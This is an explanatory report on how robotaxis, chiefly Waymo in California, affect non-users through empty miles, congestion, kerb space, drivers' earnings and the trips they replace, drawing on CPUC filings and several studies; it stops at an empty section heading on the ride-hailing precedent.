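# Side effects of robotaxis on people who do not use them: traffic, streets and neighbourhoods

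## What are the side effects of robotaxis, and who bears them?

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi that a company runs as part of a fleet. As of late 2026, robotaxis carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, a number of Chinese cities and a few other places. They use ordinary public roads, so many people who never ride in them still encounter them: other drivers, bus passengers, cyclists, pedestrians, firefighters on a call, and residents of streets where the cars wait for customers. Some of these people gain and some lose, and hardly any of them chose to have robotaxis on their roads, which raises a separate moral question. Most of the disputed side effects, such as traffic, blocked lanes, noise, competition for kerb space and crashes, have come with ordinary cars for a century, but constant recording by cameras is newer.

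### How a robotaxi service works

*Regulating Robotaxis*, by the law professors Smith and Wansley (2026), defines robotaxis as "motor vehicles without human drivers that are available on demand to paying customers". *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide from NACTO, the North American association of city transport officials, describes the service as working like ride-hailing (rides booked through apps such as Uber and Lyft), but without the driver.

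A passenger requests a ride in an app. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, takes requests through its own app and in some cities through Uber's, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Dispatch software picks a car, usually one nearby, which drives empty to the pick-up point and stops at or near the kerb. Once the passenger gets in, the car drives itself along the route, tracking its surroundings with cameras and other sensors. When the driving software can't determine what to do, company staff can advise it from a distance, which the industry calls remote assistance. Waymo's staff did this about four times for every 100 rides in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). At the destination, the car stops again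 to let the passenger out.

What a robotaxi does after dropping off a passenger matters a good deal to everyone else. It may get another request immediately and drive to that pick-up. Otherwise it waits, either parked or driving, perhaps towards a district where the company expects customers. Eventually it goes to a depot for charging, cleaning and repairs. A private car spends most of those hours parked.

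Two measures describe this cycle. Vehicle miles travelled (VMT) is the total distance that a set of vehicles drives, with or without passengers. Empty miles, or deadheading, are the miles a taxi drives without a passenger, either while waiting for a request or on the way to a pick-up. If a car cruises for one mile, drives another mile to a customer and then carries that customer for four, it adds six miles to VMT, two of them empty. The car takes up road space for all six. In California, nearly half of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 were empty.

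### How large the fleets are

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, as Oh notes in *Waymos now serving more than 500 000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* gives later figures of 250,000 in April 2025, more than 400,000 in early February 2026 and 500,000 in late March. The public figure hardly changed after that. In mid-November a spokesperson still put it at "over half a million", which is a minimum, so rides may have grown somewhat, but the company had been aiming for a million by the end of the year. Its weekly driverless miles rose from roughly 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million by late November. Miles are probably a better guide than rides to how often people outside the cars will encounter one.

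Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, citing unnamed people interviewed by the news site Semafor. In September Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

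Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes for each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg's estimates from September: more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, more than 300 in Austin, more than 200 each in Atlanta and Miami, and around a hundred or fewer in each of the newer markets. Denver had a few dozen. Living alongside Waymo's cars is therefore rather different in Denver than in San Francisco, even though the company and the software are the same.

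California's share of the rides is larger than its share of the cars. Data from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, show 1,528,823 Waymo rides in the state in September 2026. Hubbard calculates that this is about 357,000 a week, which would be roughly seven in ten of Waymo's rides nationwide. Most of what has been measured about robotaxis concerns Waymo in California, partly because most of the company's rides happen there and partly because the state collects the figures.

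The Chinese figures come mainly from company results. Baidu (2026) told investors that its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, gave 3.2 million driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, with a peak of over 350,000 in one week in March. Apollo Go had reached 30 cities worldwide by October, and its cars covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). That is about 21 million miles, compared with the 33 million that Waymo drove in California alone. Among Apollo Go's rivals, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and WeRide had more than 1,800 on 31 July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026).

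Comparisons between companies are unreliable. Huxiu warns that the firms count their fleets differently. Distance figures are also hard to compare, since only about 220 million of the 330 million "autonomous" kilometres that Baidu had logged by May were fully driverless. A city on a company's list may have a large paid service or a handful of test cars.

Outside the United States and China, most operations are small or still in trials. Apollo Go runs a commercial driverless service in Dubai and is testing in London. Pony AI reported in a stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), that it began driverless rides for invited passengers in Zagreb in September 2026 and has started road tests in Manchester. Waymo (2026) said it was preparing for more than 20 further cities, including London and Tokyo.

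### External costs and benefits

A robotaxi fare covers the company's costs, and the passenger gets a trip worth at least the price, but neither has to consider how the ride affects anyone else. When a transaction affects other people in ways its price does not reflect, the harms are called external costs and the gains are called external benefits.

The idea goes back to the English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he described cases where a paid service also happens to help or harm third parties, and nobody can charge them for the benefit or compensate them for the harm. One of his examples was motor cars wearing out road surfaces. In a robotaxi ride, the company serves the passenger, and the third parties are the non-users.

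An extra car on a busy road adds to congestion by lengthening the queue at a traffic light or filling a gap that somebody else would have used. If it slows 1,000 other road users by 0.6 seconds each, none of them will notice, but together they lose ten minutes. The passenger in the extra car does not compensate them for that time.

In symbols, if *q* vehicles are on the road and each takes time *t*(*q*) to get through, the total time is *q* × *t*(*q*). One more vehicle raises that total by about *t*(*q*) + *q* × *t*′(*q*), where *t*′(*q*) is the extra time each vehicle loses because of the added one. The first term is the added vehicle's own travel time, which its passenger bears. The second term is the external cost, here 1,000 × 0.6 seconds.

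Its size depends heavily on the hour and the street. At four in the morning *t*′(*q*) is close to zero and an extra car delays nobody. When a road is near capacity, a few more cars can cause a long queue. The size also depends on how many people are in the other vehicles. Smith and Wansley cite an average of 1.5 people per American household vehicle, so the people in 1,000 delayed cars would lose about fifteen minutes in total, while delaying one full bus would delay dozens of people. An empty robotaxi on its way to a pick-up delays other traffic as much as a full one.

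If the people in the queue value their time at $18 an hour, ten minutes of it is worth $3. A $3 fee would give the passenger or the company a reason to take the delay into account.

Robotaxis can also delay other cars in their own fleet. Smith and Wansley recall a ride in which the Waymo carrying one of them could not change lanes because the Waymo alongside did not make room, and there were more Waymos ahead and behind. A company that owned a fifth of the cars on a road would bear roughly a fifth of the delay its cars caused, which would give it some incentive to reduce that delay. Waymo has about 1,200 cars across the San Francisco area, far less than a fifth of the cars on the region's roads as a whole, so nearly all the delay its cars cause there falls on others.

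Benefits can also be external. If a robotaxi is less likely to hit a pedestrian than the driver it replaces, the pedestrian is better off and pays nothing for it. If robotaxi passengers give up their own cars, the city needs fewer parking spaces and could turn some of them into pavements or bicycle lanes. Smith and Wansley consider this one of the better reasons to welcome robotaxis. These gains have to be weighed against the ten minutes, and in principle they could outweigh them.

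### Losses that work through prices

Robotaxis also hurt some people by competing with them for fares. In August 2026, a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta said its members had seen lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo arrived, although it had collected no hard data (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*).

If the drivers are right that robotaxis reduce their earnings, some of the money they lose goes to the robotaxi company as revenue, and some stays with passengers if fares fall. Nobody gains the ten minutes lost in the traffic queue. Economists call the drivers' kind of loss pecuniary and leave it out of the sum of external costs, because counting it would treat a transfer between people as waste. Time that drivers spend idle between fares is harder to classify, because some of it is waste. Leaving the lost income out of the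 sum doesn't make it small for a driver with a car loan, or settle whether the city should help. But a charge meant to reduce rush-hour traffic is a poor way to replace someone's income, and a fund for retraining drivers doesn't reduce traffic.

The distinction is not always clear. If enough passengers leave a bus route for robotaxis, the operator may cut the service, and the people who still depended on it suffer a loss that is not offset by a payment to anyone. Smith and Wansley give the example of a disabled person who needs help getting into an ordinary car and would be worse off if private robotaxis displaced public transport that must meet stricter accessibility rules. They also worry that one or two companies might dominate the market and then raise fares, but that is chiefly a risk to passengers.

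### Which non-users meet which effect

- Other drivers and bus passengers lose time when robotaxis add to traffic, and save some if the cars replace others that would have taken up more road.
- Firefighters, police officers and ambulance crews can find a robotaxi in their way. NACTO advises cities to plan for moving stranded cars, and suggests that for a vehicle with no steering wheel the best answer in an emergency may be to push it aside with a large vehicle.
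- People who live near a depot or charging site may get more traffic on local streets and noise through the night.
- Cyclists, delivery drivers and shopkeepers lose kerb space, or a clear bicycle lane, when cars stop to pick up and drop off. They could gain space if demand for parking falls.
- Anyone in public view may end up in a recording. The concern in Smith and Wansley is less that the cars need cameras to drive than that companies might use or share the footage for something else.
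- Pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles face a changed risk of a crash, which may be lower or higher than before.

Some effects reach people who never see the cars. Generating electricity for electric robotaxis can cause pollution elsewhere, and the cars' tyres shed plastic particles as they wear.

NACTO represents city transport departments, many of which have little or no authority over robotaxis and would like more. Its guide describes these problems but does not measure them. According to the guide, city staff rarely have the data they would need to do so. The list is a fair account of what officials worry about, but we need separate evidence to determine how large each effect is and, in some cases, whether it is a harm or a benefit on balance.

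### What robotaxis change

Ordinary cars already impose most of these effects. They queue, double-park, idle under bedroom windows and hit people, and quite a few carry dashboard cameras. A city would therefore learn very little from counting the delays caused by Waymos unless it also counted those caused by private cars. The useful comparison is between a street with the robotaxi and the same street with whatever would have been there instead.

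The result in the ten-minute example depends on what the passenger would have done without the robotaxi. If the passenger would have driven the same road at the same hour, the robotaxi adds no delay there, and only its empty driving before and after the trip is new. If the passenger would have taken a bus that runs anyway, all ten minutes are new. The same is true if the passenger would have stayed at home, but then the trip itself also counts as a gain.

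The lack of a driver has several effects. Nobody is at the wheel to read a firefighter's hand signal or to move the car when somebody knocks on the window. It also removes the risk of a driver who is drunk, tired or looking at a phone. An hour of waiting or circling costs the company less because it doesn't pay a driver for that time. Pony.ai's technology chief says that 100 of its robotaxis need only three people for daily operations, although Huxiu points out that the company has not made clear whether this includes remote assistance, engineers and head-office staff. If the true number is anywhere near that, keeping an empty car on the road is cheap for the company.

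Robotaxis also have different side effects because they operate in fleets. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake at the same time, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary more. A depot concentrates on one block the arrivals and departures that private cars spread across a suburb. However, a regulator can contact a fleet's owner directly. Smith and Wansley observe that stricter rules for all drivers meet resistance nearly everywhere because 92 percent of American households have a motor vehicle, while a rule for robotaxis affects only a few companies, which are better able to comply. They expect such rules to become harder to pass as the service becomes popular, as cities found with Uber.

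## How many miles do robotaxis drive empty?

Waymo's cars in California drive a little over 40% of their miles with nobody inside. The share fell quickly in the first months of paid service and has changed by only a few percentage points since mid-2025. Almost all the public evidence comes from one set of state filings, and some of the disagreement about empty miles arises from what those filings count.

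### The three periods

The CPUC divides the miles of a driverless passenger service into three periods. Period 1 covers the miles a car drives after a drop-off while it is neither carrying a passenger nor on its way to one. Period 2 runs from where the car accepts a request to the pick-up, and Period 3 from the pick-up to the drop-off. Empty miles are the sum of Periods 1 and 2, and the occupied share is Period 3 miles divided by total miles.

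Period 1 mileage includes several kinds of driving, such as circling the block, crossing town to a busier district and heading to the depot with a low battery. The monthly totals don't separate them. Parked cars add no miles, but the agency asks separately for the hours that cars spend between rides. The count is supposed to exclude test drives, and in July 2022 Waymo corrected some early filings that had included them, according to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*.

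Companies file these figures every quarter. Since September 2024, Waymo has been the only one filing as a full commercial service, while Zoox and a few others file as pilots. In practice, California's robotaxi miles are therefore Waymo's. Waymo withholds much of the detail on individual trips as confidential, but the monthly totals for each period are public.

### Waymo's first 29 months of paid service

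Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (2026), added up those monthly totals from August 2023, when Waymo began full-time commercial service in San Francisco, to December 2025. Over that period, Waymo completed 13.8 million trips in California and drove 86.3 million miles, 53.6 percent of them with passengers on board. Trips, miles and passengers each grew by about 15 percent a month on average, fast enough to double every five months.

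In the first month the occupied share was 36 percent. It rose as the service grew, then levelled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 in August 2023 to about 2.8 at the end of 2025. The time cars spent between passengers also fell, to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025, compared with an average of 28.6 minutes over the whole period.

The cars drove 86.3 million miles for 13.8 million trips, an average of about 6.25 miles per trip. They carried a passenger for 3.35 of those miles, or 53.6 percent, and drove the other 2.9 empty. Because the service grew so fast, about three-quarters of the trips in the study took place in 2025, so these averages mostly describe that year.

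Ars Technica's *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* reports a separate analysis of the same filings, covering January 2024 to September 2025, by Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at UC Berkeley. It also found that 44 percent of the miles were empty, and that the cars had no request to answer for two-thirds of those empty miles. The 44 percent seems to describe the end of that period rather than the average. The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization* gives 51.5 percent for January 2024 and 44.3 percent for September 2025, and the monthly totals for all 21 months work out at about 47 percent. The agreement between the two analyses suggests the arithmetic is right, but they are not independent evidence, since both rely on what Waymo reported.

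### Longer rides

The website Platform Aeronaut compiles the CPUC filings and has monthly figures up to June 2026. Dividing each month's totals by the number of rides that month shows where the improvement came from.

| Month | Rides | Period 1 miles per ride | Period 2 miles per ride | Period 3 miles per ride | Occupied share | Minutes between rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 72,595 | 1.80 | 1.12 | 2.71 | 48% | 37 |
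| December 2024 | 541,378 | 2.33 | 0.79 | 3.02 | 49% | 27 |
| December 2025 | 1,257,187 | 2.08 | 0.83 | 3.79 | 57% | 19 |
| June 2026 | 1,348,926 | 1.77 | 1.03 | 3.89 | 58% | 17 |

The robotaxis drove 2.92 empty miles per ride in December 2023 and 2.91 two years later. Nearly all of the fall that Abdelhalim found, from 5.1 miles to 2.8, therefore happened in the first four months, when the service was tiny. After that, empty driving varied between about 2.6 and 3.5 miles per ride, with no lasting improvement.

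The average passenger ride grew from 2.7 miles in December 2023 to 3.8 in December 2025. Abdelhalim thinks the growth since mid-2025 probably came from Waymo's expansion into lower-density suburbs and onto freeways. Each ride still involves nearly three miles of empty driving, so longer rides raise the share of miles driven with a passenger. This makes the service more efficient per mile of travel, but it helps people who live on streets where the cars wait less, because the empty driving per ride hasn't fallen.

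In the first half of 2026, Waymo reported driving 54.5 million miles in California, 58 percent of them with a passenger. Its cars drove another 27.5 percent while waiting for a ride request (Period 1) and 14.6 percent on the way to a pickup (Period 2). For each ride, they averaged 3.9 miles with a passenger and 2.8 miles empty. These totals omit some rides, though probably few, because Waymo's pilot filings leave some cells blank.

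The occupied share was highest in April and May, at a little over 59 percent. Hubbard's count put the empty share at nearly half in the third quarter, so some of this gain seems to have disappeared over the summer. It is too early to say whether the drop was seasonal, resulted from adding cars and territory, or had another cause.

### Passengers per mile of driving

A passenger-mile is one person carried one mile. Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis* gives the example of three people sharing a five-mile ride, which counts as 15 passenger-miles. Comparing passenger-miles with the miles the cars drive gives a rough idea of how much passenger travel a city gets for each mile of robotaxi traffic.

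Waymo's trips carried about 1.4 passengers on average, a figure that hardly moved during Abdelhalim's study. Multiplying it by the occupied share gives

0.536 × 1.4 ≈ 0.75 passenger-miles per vehicle mile.

When someone drives alone, the car carries one traveller for every mile. A Waymo carries an average of about 0.75 over all the miles it drives, half the American household average of 1.5 people per vehicle.

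The 0.75 is approximate because 1.4 is an average per trip, not per mile. If two friends share a one-mile ride and a third person rides nine miles alone, the average trip carries 1.5 people, but the average mile carries only 1.1. Waymo also reports passenger-miles directly, which avoids this problem. In 2025 it reported 48.2 million passenger-miles on 66.7 million vehicle miles, or 0.72 per vehicle mile, so its longer rides seem to carry slightly fewer people. The solo driver's 1.0 is also slightly too high, because it counts miles spent looking for parking.

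The figures for 2026 are harder to use. The ratio rose from 0.69 in the first quarter to 0.90 in the second because the number of passengers per ride jumped from 1.26 in March to 1.56 in April. People's habits rarely change that much in a month, so a change in how Waymo counts passengers seems more likely. Unless the jump turns out to be real, an estimate between 0.7 and 0.75 is safer.

### Why the cars drive empty

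Central control of robotaxis has not cut empty driving to very low levels, for several reasons. Many people in the industry expected that it would, because a company that directs every car can in principle send the nearest one to each customer and stop cars from wandering. The transport writer David Zipper, quoted in Streetsblog California's *Why, Robot* (2026), recalls industry insiders promising this.

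Robotaxis drive empty partly because more people travel in one direction than the other at certain times of day. Suppose that 100 people an hour each take a robotaxi from a residential district to downtown in the morning, and 60 ride the other way. Forty more cars an hour then arrive downtown than leave with passengers. If those cars drive back empty, 40 of the 200 trips between the two districts, or 20 percent, carry nobody, however good the dispatch software is. The company could leave the surplus cars downtown until the evening, but it would need more cars to serve the morning customers.

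Driving to a depot to charge adds empty miles. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) describes a Waymo operation in San Francisco that has relied mostly on one depot, on Toland Street in the south-east of the city, for charging, cleaning and repairs. The depot is some way from the Financial District, where demand is high, and further from the Sunset District. Waymo's electric Jaguars have a range of about 250 miles. At a steady 30 to 40 miles an hour, a battery could run down in about six hours, so a car may visit the depot more than once a day, for an hour or so each time. City traffic is usually slower, so the battery would last longer, but the number of trips to the depot depends mainly on distance driven.

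Trips to and from the depot might add nearly half a mile of empty driving per ride, or about a quarter of all Period 1 driving. This rough estimate assumes that a car leaves the depot at 80 percent charge and returns at 20 percent, which gives it about 150 miles, enough for 22 rides at the June 2026 figure of 6.7 miles per ride. It also assumes that the depot is five miles from customers, so each round trip adds ten empty miles. The five miles is a guess, and more depots would reduce the empty miles.

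Afèche and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a company should run such a fleet. After each ride, the manager can leave the car where it is, move it empty to another district or send it to charge. The best policy is a simple rule that sets a battery threshold for each district. A car below the threshold should return to the depot, while one above it may be worth moving elsewhere. Cars in the model also use charge while standing still, so leaving one idle far from the depot has a drawback too.

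The manager in this model maximises revenue minus the company's own cost of moving cars, without counting delays to other road users. The company therefore profits from an empty trip that costs it two dollars and brings in three, even if the trip causes two dollars' worth of delay to people queuing behind the car. Better software can remove empty trips that lose the company money, but it may also find profitable ones that a human dispatcher would have missed.

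Customers also dislike waiting. To reach them within a few minutes, a company has to keep some cars idle and spread them around the city, including in places where the next request may not come for a while. With fewer idle cars, the company would have less driving in Period 1, but customers would wait longer and cars would drive further to pick them up.

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Cars Mean Way More Traffic* (2026) reports on a study by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, which found that robotaxis in California spend about 58 percent of their empty time in a parking space. This fits the CPUC figures reasonably well. If a car has 18 minutes between rides and parks for 58 percent of that time, it drives for about seven and a half minutes. To cover 2.9 miles in that time, it would have to average 23 miles an hour, which is plausible with some freeway driving. Some cars may drive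 around more or less aimlessly, as Streetsblog California describes, but Period 1 miles alone can't show this.

Robotaxis spend more of their waiting time driving where parking is scarce. In *We Have More in Common With Urbanists Than You Might Think* (Streetsblog USA, 2026), a Waymo policy manager cites a model by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Irvine in which letting robotaxis wait at the kerb cut empty miles by more than 60 percent. Waymo funded that study, as *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (Streetsblog SF, 2026) points out, and the cars may already wait in any legal space under the usual rules and fees. Waymo's real cars already park for more than half of their empty time, so the saving still available is probably smaller than the model's. Some of the shortage results from Waymo's own rules. Waymo says it allows only one waiting car on each side of a block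 and avoids using the same spot repeatedly, which spares the neighbours but presumably makes the next car drive further.

### Why Period 2 shrank and Period 1 did not

Abdelhalim found that the share of miles Waymo's cars drove to reach a customer fell slowly and steadily, from about a fifth in late 2023 to about an eighth by late 2025. The share driven while waiting for a request (Period 1) went up and down with no clear trend. The drive to reach a customer probably became a smaller share because more cars and more customers let Waymo spread the fleet more evenly, so the nearest free car was closer.

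A standard result in geometry shows how this works. Suppose idle cars are scattered at random, with *ρ* of them per square mile. The chance that there is no car within distance *r* of a customer is e^(−π*ρr*²), and adding this up over all distances gives an average distance to the nearest car of

1 / (2√*ρ*).

With one idle car per square mile, the nearest is on average half a mile from a rider in a straight line. With four per square mile, the average falls to a quarter of a mile. Adding idle cars therefore brings diminishing returns, since a company needs four times as many to halve the distance.

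The distance Waymo's cars drove to a pick-up fell by about a quarter between December 2023 and December 2025, from 1.12 miles to 0.83, which is less than the formula predicts. Over the same period, the total time its cars spent between passengers, a rough guide to how many were idle, rose about ninefold. In a fixed area, that should have cut the distance to about a third of what it was. The obvious reason for the smaller drop is that Waymo opened in Los Angeles and expanded into the suburbs, so the extra cars had far more ground to cover.

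A bigger fleet doesn't reduce Period 1 driving in a similar way, because it doesn't move the depot closer or make the morning's journeys balance the evening's. Abdelhalim told Streetsblog California that a company sending cars out from a depot needs a good deal of empty driving to distribute them, whereas ride-hailing drivers start from home and are already spread out to some extent. A larger fleet also has more cars to distribute, which cancels some of the benefit of having more of them near customers.

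The time between rides fell from 37 minutes to 19 over those two years, but the Period 1 miles driven in each gap rose slightly, from 1.8 to 2.1. The cars apparently cut their standing time more than their driving time. The shorter gaps therefore mostly benefited the company, which got more rides out of each car.

Between January and June 2026, empty driving in Period 1 fell from 32 to 26 percent of all miles, while empty driving in Period 2 rose from 13 to 15 percent. A plausible explanation is that the cars were busier. Rides grew but idle hours didn't, so each request had fewer free cars nearby, and the car sent had further to drive. If so, a company can reduce empty miles only so far by keeping its cars busier, because longer drives in Period 2 offset some of the reduction in Period 1.

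### Ride-hailing and smaller fleets

The share of miles that Waymo's cars drive empty is close to that of competing ride-hailing services. Abdelhalim cites a 2019 report by Henao, Marshall and Janson, which estimated that ride-hailing cars drove empty for more than 40 percent of their miles. That figure describes Uber and Lyft before the pandemic, but more recent estimates are similar. Waymo's policy manager uses "roughly 40 percent" for both ride-hailing and robotaxi fleets.

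The share of miles that ride-hailing cars drive empty varies by city. In New York, Uber and Lyft cars drive 0.49 empty miles for each occupied one in the Hunter College comparison, so about a third of their miles are empty. The measured share also depends on whether a study counts the driver's trip from home to the first customer of the day. Leaving out that trip, which is also empty driving, makes ride-hailing look better. Overall, Waymo's cars appear to run about as empty as ride-hailing cars do, and perhaps somewhat emptier than those in the densest markets.

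New services drive a larger share of their miles empty. Amazon's Zoox, which completed only about 60,000 rides in California in the first half of 2026, drove 75 percent of its miles empty in January and 57 percent in June, according to Platform Aeronaut. Waymo drove 64 percent empty in its first month. A city whose robotaxi service is a few months old should probably expect figures closer to these than to California's current average. Several companies building up fleets in the same city may together drive more empty miles than one company serving the same customers, because each has to spread its own idle cars over the same streets.

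### Waymo's reply

Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher told Streetsblog NYC in July 2026 that empty driving in California was "decreasing over time" as the company used its fleet more efficiently. Waymo also argues that it has a stronger reason than Uber or Lyft to cut empty miles, because it owns its cars, pays for their electricity and wear, and bears the risk of a crash on every mile. Uber and Lyft leave most of those costs to their drivers.

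Waymo has some incentive to limit empty miles because it pays for each one. But with no driver to pay, those miles are cheap, and they let the company offer its customers shorter waits.

Streetsblog USA's article adds that a denser city should have fewer empty miles because the next passenger is closer. That is surely true of the drive to a pick-up (Period 2), but this made up only about a third of Waymo's empty driving in the first half of 2026. Density may also reduce the rest by bringing the next request sooner, but robotaxis would still drive empty to and from depots, and back for more commuters when most are travelling the same way.

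Teicher was right that the share of miles driven empty was falling in the figures available that July, but the total number of empty miles rose. Waymo's cars drove about 212,000 empty miles in California in December 2023 and about 3.8 million in June 2026, an eighteenfold increase, while rides rose nineteenfold.

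## Do robotaxis add traffic or replace other cars?

Waymo's cars drove 6.25 miles for the average ride in California, but not all of those miles were extra traffic. Some passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber, which would also have driven some distance without a passenger. Others would have driven themselves, caught a bus or stayed at home. How much traffic a ride adds depends on which of these it replaced, and that is much harder to find out than how far the car drove.

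### The arithmetic of one ride

The average robotaxi ride in Abdelhalim's data involved 6.25 miles of driving, 3.35 with a passenger on board and about 2.9 empty. If it replaces a ride-hailing trip of the same length, and ride-hailing cars drive 40 percent of their miles empty, the ride-hailing car would have driven 3.35 ÷ 0.6, or about 5.6 miles, so the robotaxi adds about 0.7. If the passenger would have driven their own car, the robotaxi adds only its empty miles, about 2.9. If they would have walked, stayed at home or caught a bus that runs anyway, it adds all 6.25 miles.

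Waymo's rides have since become longer, and its cars drive a slightly smaller share of their miles without a passenger, which changes some of these results. The table gives the net change in miles for the average ride up to December 2025 and for the average ride in June 2026. In June 2026, a car drove an average of 6.69 miles per ride, including 3.89 with a passenger.

| What the passenger would otherwise have done | Average ride to December 2025 | Average ride in June 2026 |
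|---|---|---|
| Taken a ride-hailing car (40% empty) | +0.67 | +0.21 |
| Driven their own car | +2.90 | +2.80 |
| Had a lift from someone who then drove home | −0.45 | −1.09 |
| Taken a bus, walked or stayed at home | +6.25 | +6.69 |

A robotaxi saves miles only when it replaces a lift, such as when a parent drives a teenager to football practice and comes straight back, covering the distance twice. The figure for people driving themselves excludes any miles they would have driven looking for parking.

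For a whole fleet, let *h* be the share of rides that replace ride-hailing and *c* the share that replace people driving themselves, and suppose that the rest replace no car at all. With the figures up to 2025, the average ride then adds

6.25 − 5.58*h* − 3.35*c* miles.

If half the passengers came from ride-hailing, a quarter from their own cars and a quarter from buses, walking or staying at home, each ride would add about 2.6 miles of driving on average. The last group would account for 60 percent of the added miles, so a survey that misjudged its size would get the total badly wrong. Mixing up Uber and Lyft passengers would not affect the total, since both groups come from ride-hailing.

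In this calculation, replacing any mix of ride-hailing and own-car trips does not reduce total miles. To do that, robotaxis would have to replace many lifts, replace ride-hailing cars that drive more than 46 percent of their miles empty, or lead people to sell their cars and drive less on other days. That last possibility concerns much larger fleets.

Extra miles can also bring benefits, since the trips worth most to passengers may be those they could not otherwise have made. Vital City, a New York policy journal, cites a 2016 finding that 43 percent of residents outside Manhattan live beyond a reasonable walk of the subway. In the Bronx, about 60 percent of households have no car. A robotaxi there might replace an hour on two buses. The same number of added miles in Midtown might replace only ten minutes on the subway, which would benefit the passenger much less.

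### What passengers gave up

The most direct evidence comes from a panel of people whose emailed receipts YipitData can analyse. The firm's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) follows 268 established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025, and compares them with 9,493 Uber customers in the same places who never used it.

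Uber trips fell by 13.8 percent among people who adopted Waymo and by 13.2 percent among everyone else, which suggests that Waymo did not mainly take rides from Uber. The adopters' total rides on Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose from 22.8 per person in the first half of 2025 to 25.3 in the first half of 2026, while the other group's fell from 12.9 to 11.4. If the adopters' total had fallen at the same rate as the other group's, they would have taken about 20 rides each in the first half of 2026, about five fewer than they did.

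Taken at face value, this means that many Waymo rides did not replace other ride-hailing trips, and each of those rides would have added between 2.9 and 6.25 miles of driving rather than 0.7. People don't get receipts for walking or driving their own cars, so we can't tell from the receipts where in that range the rides fall.

There are good reasons to be somewhat cautious about this finding. The adopters were already unusually heavy Uber users, and they chose to try Waymo. Someone whose car has broken down or who has started going out more may download a new taxi app and take more rides of every kind, without Waymo being the cause. YipitData calls its results associations for this reason. The group was also small, at 268 people. The finding fits poorly with the accounts of the Atlanta drivers who said they had lost fares to Waymo, though Atlanta is not one of the three markets.

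In a letter to San Francisco's transport authority, Waymo (2024) cited survey evidence that 36 percent of its riders in the city had used the service to connect to public transport. The company had just begun giving riders a $3 credit for trips to or from certain stations. Someone who took one Waymo to a train station in a year of riding would count towards the 36 percent, so the figure doesn't show how many trips connected to public transport. A ride to the station may reduce the miles driven if the passenger would otherwise have driven the whole way, but it adds a car to the road if they used to take the bus to the train.

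The mix presumably varies from city to city. In a Los Angeles survey that LAist describes, 91 percent of respondents travelled by private vehicle, while 30 percent walked or used a skateboard or kick scooter, the next most common category. LAist gives the high rate of private vehicle use as a main reason why Waymo and ride-hailing don't have more customers there. Robotaxis in Los Angeles therefore have many car trips they could replace, but people who drive everywhere may rarely ride in them.

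In *From Trial to Deployment*, Cai and Wang (2026) asked people to rank four ways of making ten realistic journeys of 4 to 18 kilometres in Wuhan, where Baidu's robotaxi service has run at scale since 2024. In the published example, a 4.7-kilometre journey in the evening rush hour takes 19 minutes and costs 10.42 yuan by robotaxi, compared with 18 minutes and 12 yuan by taxi, 34 minutes and 2 yuan by bus or metro, and 11 minutes and 19.74 yuan by private car. About half of the 336 respondents ranked the robotaxi first for at least five of the ten journeys.

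The survey doesn't establish what robotaxis replace, though its data could help. Everyone ranked all four options, so the second choices of people who ranked the robotaxi first would suggest what they would have used without it. The analysis only counts how often the robotaxi came first. The rankings are also stated choices rather than actual trips, and the researchers recruited many of the respondents at Apollo Go's own pick-up points, where people are more likely to favour the service.

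The Wuhan survey shows how much the answers may depend on price. Cai and Wang describe fares there as heavily subsidised, at roughly a third of the usual taxi rate, though the gap in their example is much smaller. Only 36 percent of respondents said they would keep using robotaxis frequently if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of taxis. A fleet charging a third of the taxi fare will probably attract more bus passengers than one charging the full fare, so a finding from a subsidised launch may not hold a few years later.

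Neither receipts nor surveys measure traffic itself. A study of traffic would have to compare speeds or traffic counts before and after robotaxis arrived, and separate their effect from everything else that changed. None of the evidence above does this for San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin or Wuhan. The effect would also be hard to detect while fleets are small. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, with data up to September 2025, shows that driverless taxis made only a fraction of the state's taxi trips, and a few more people returning to the office could easily hide their effect on a city's average speed. Comparing streets just inside and just outside a service area, before and after it expands, would be more likely to reveal an effect.

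### The ride-hailing precedent

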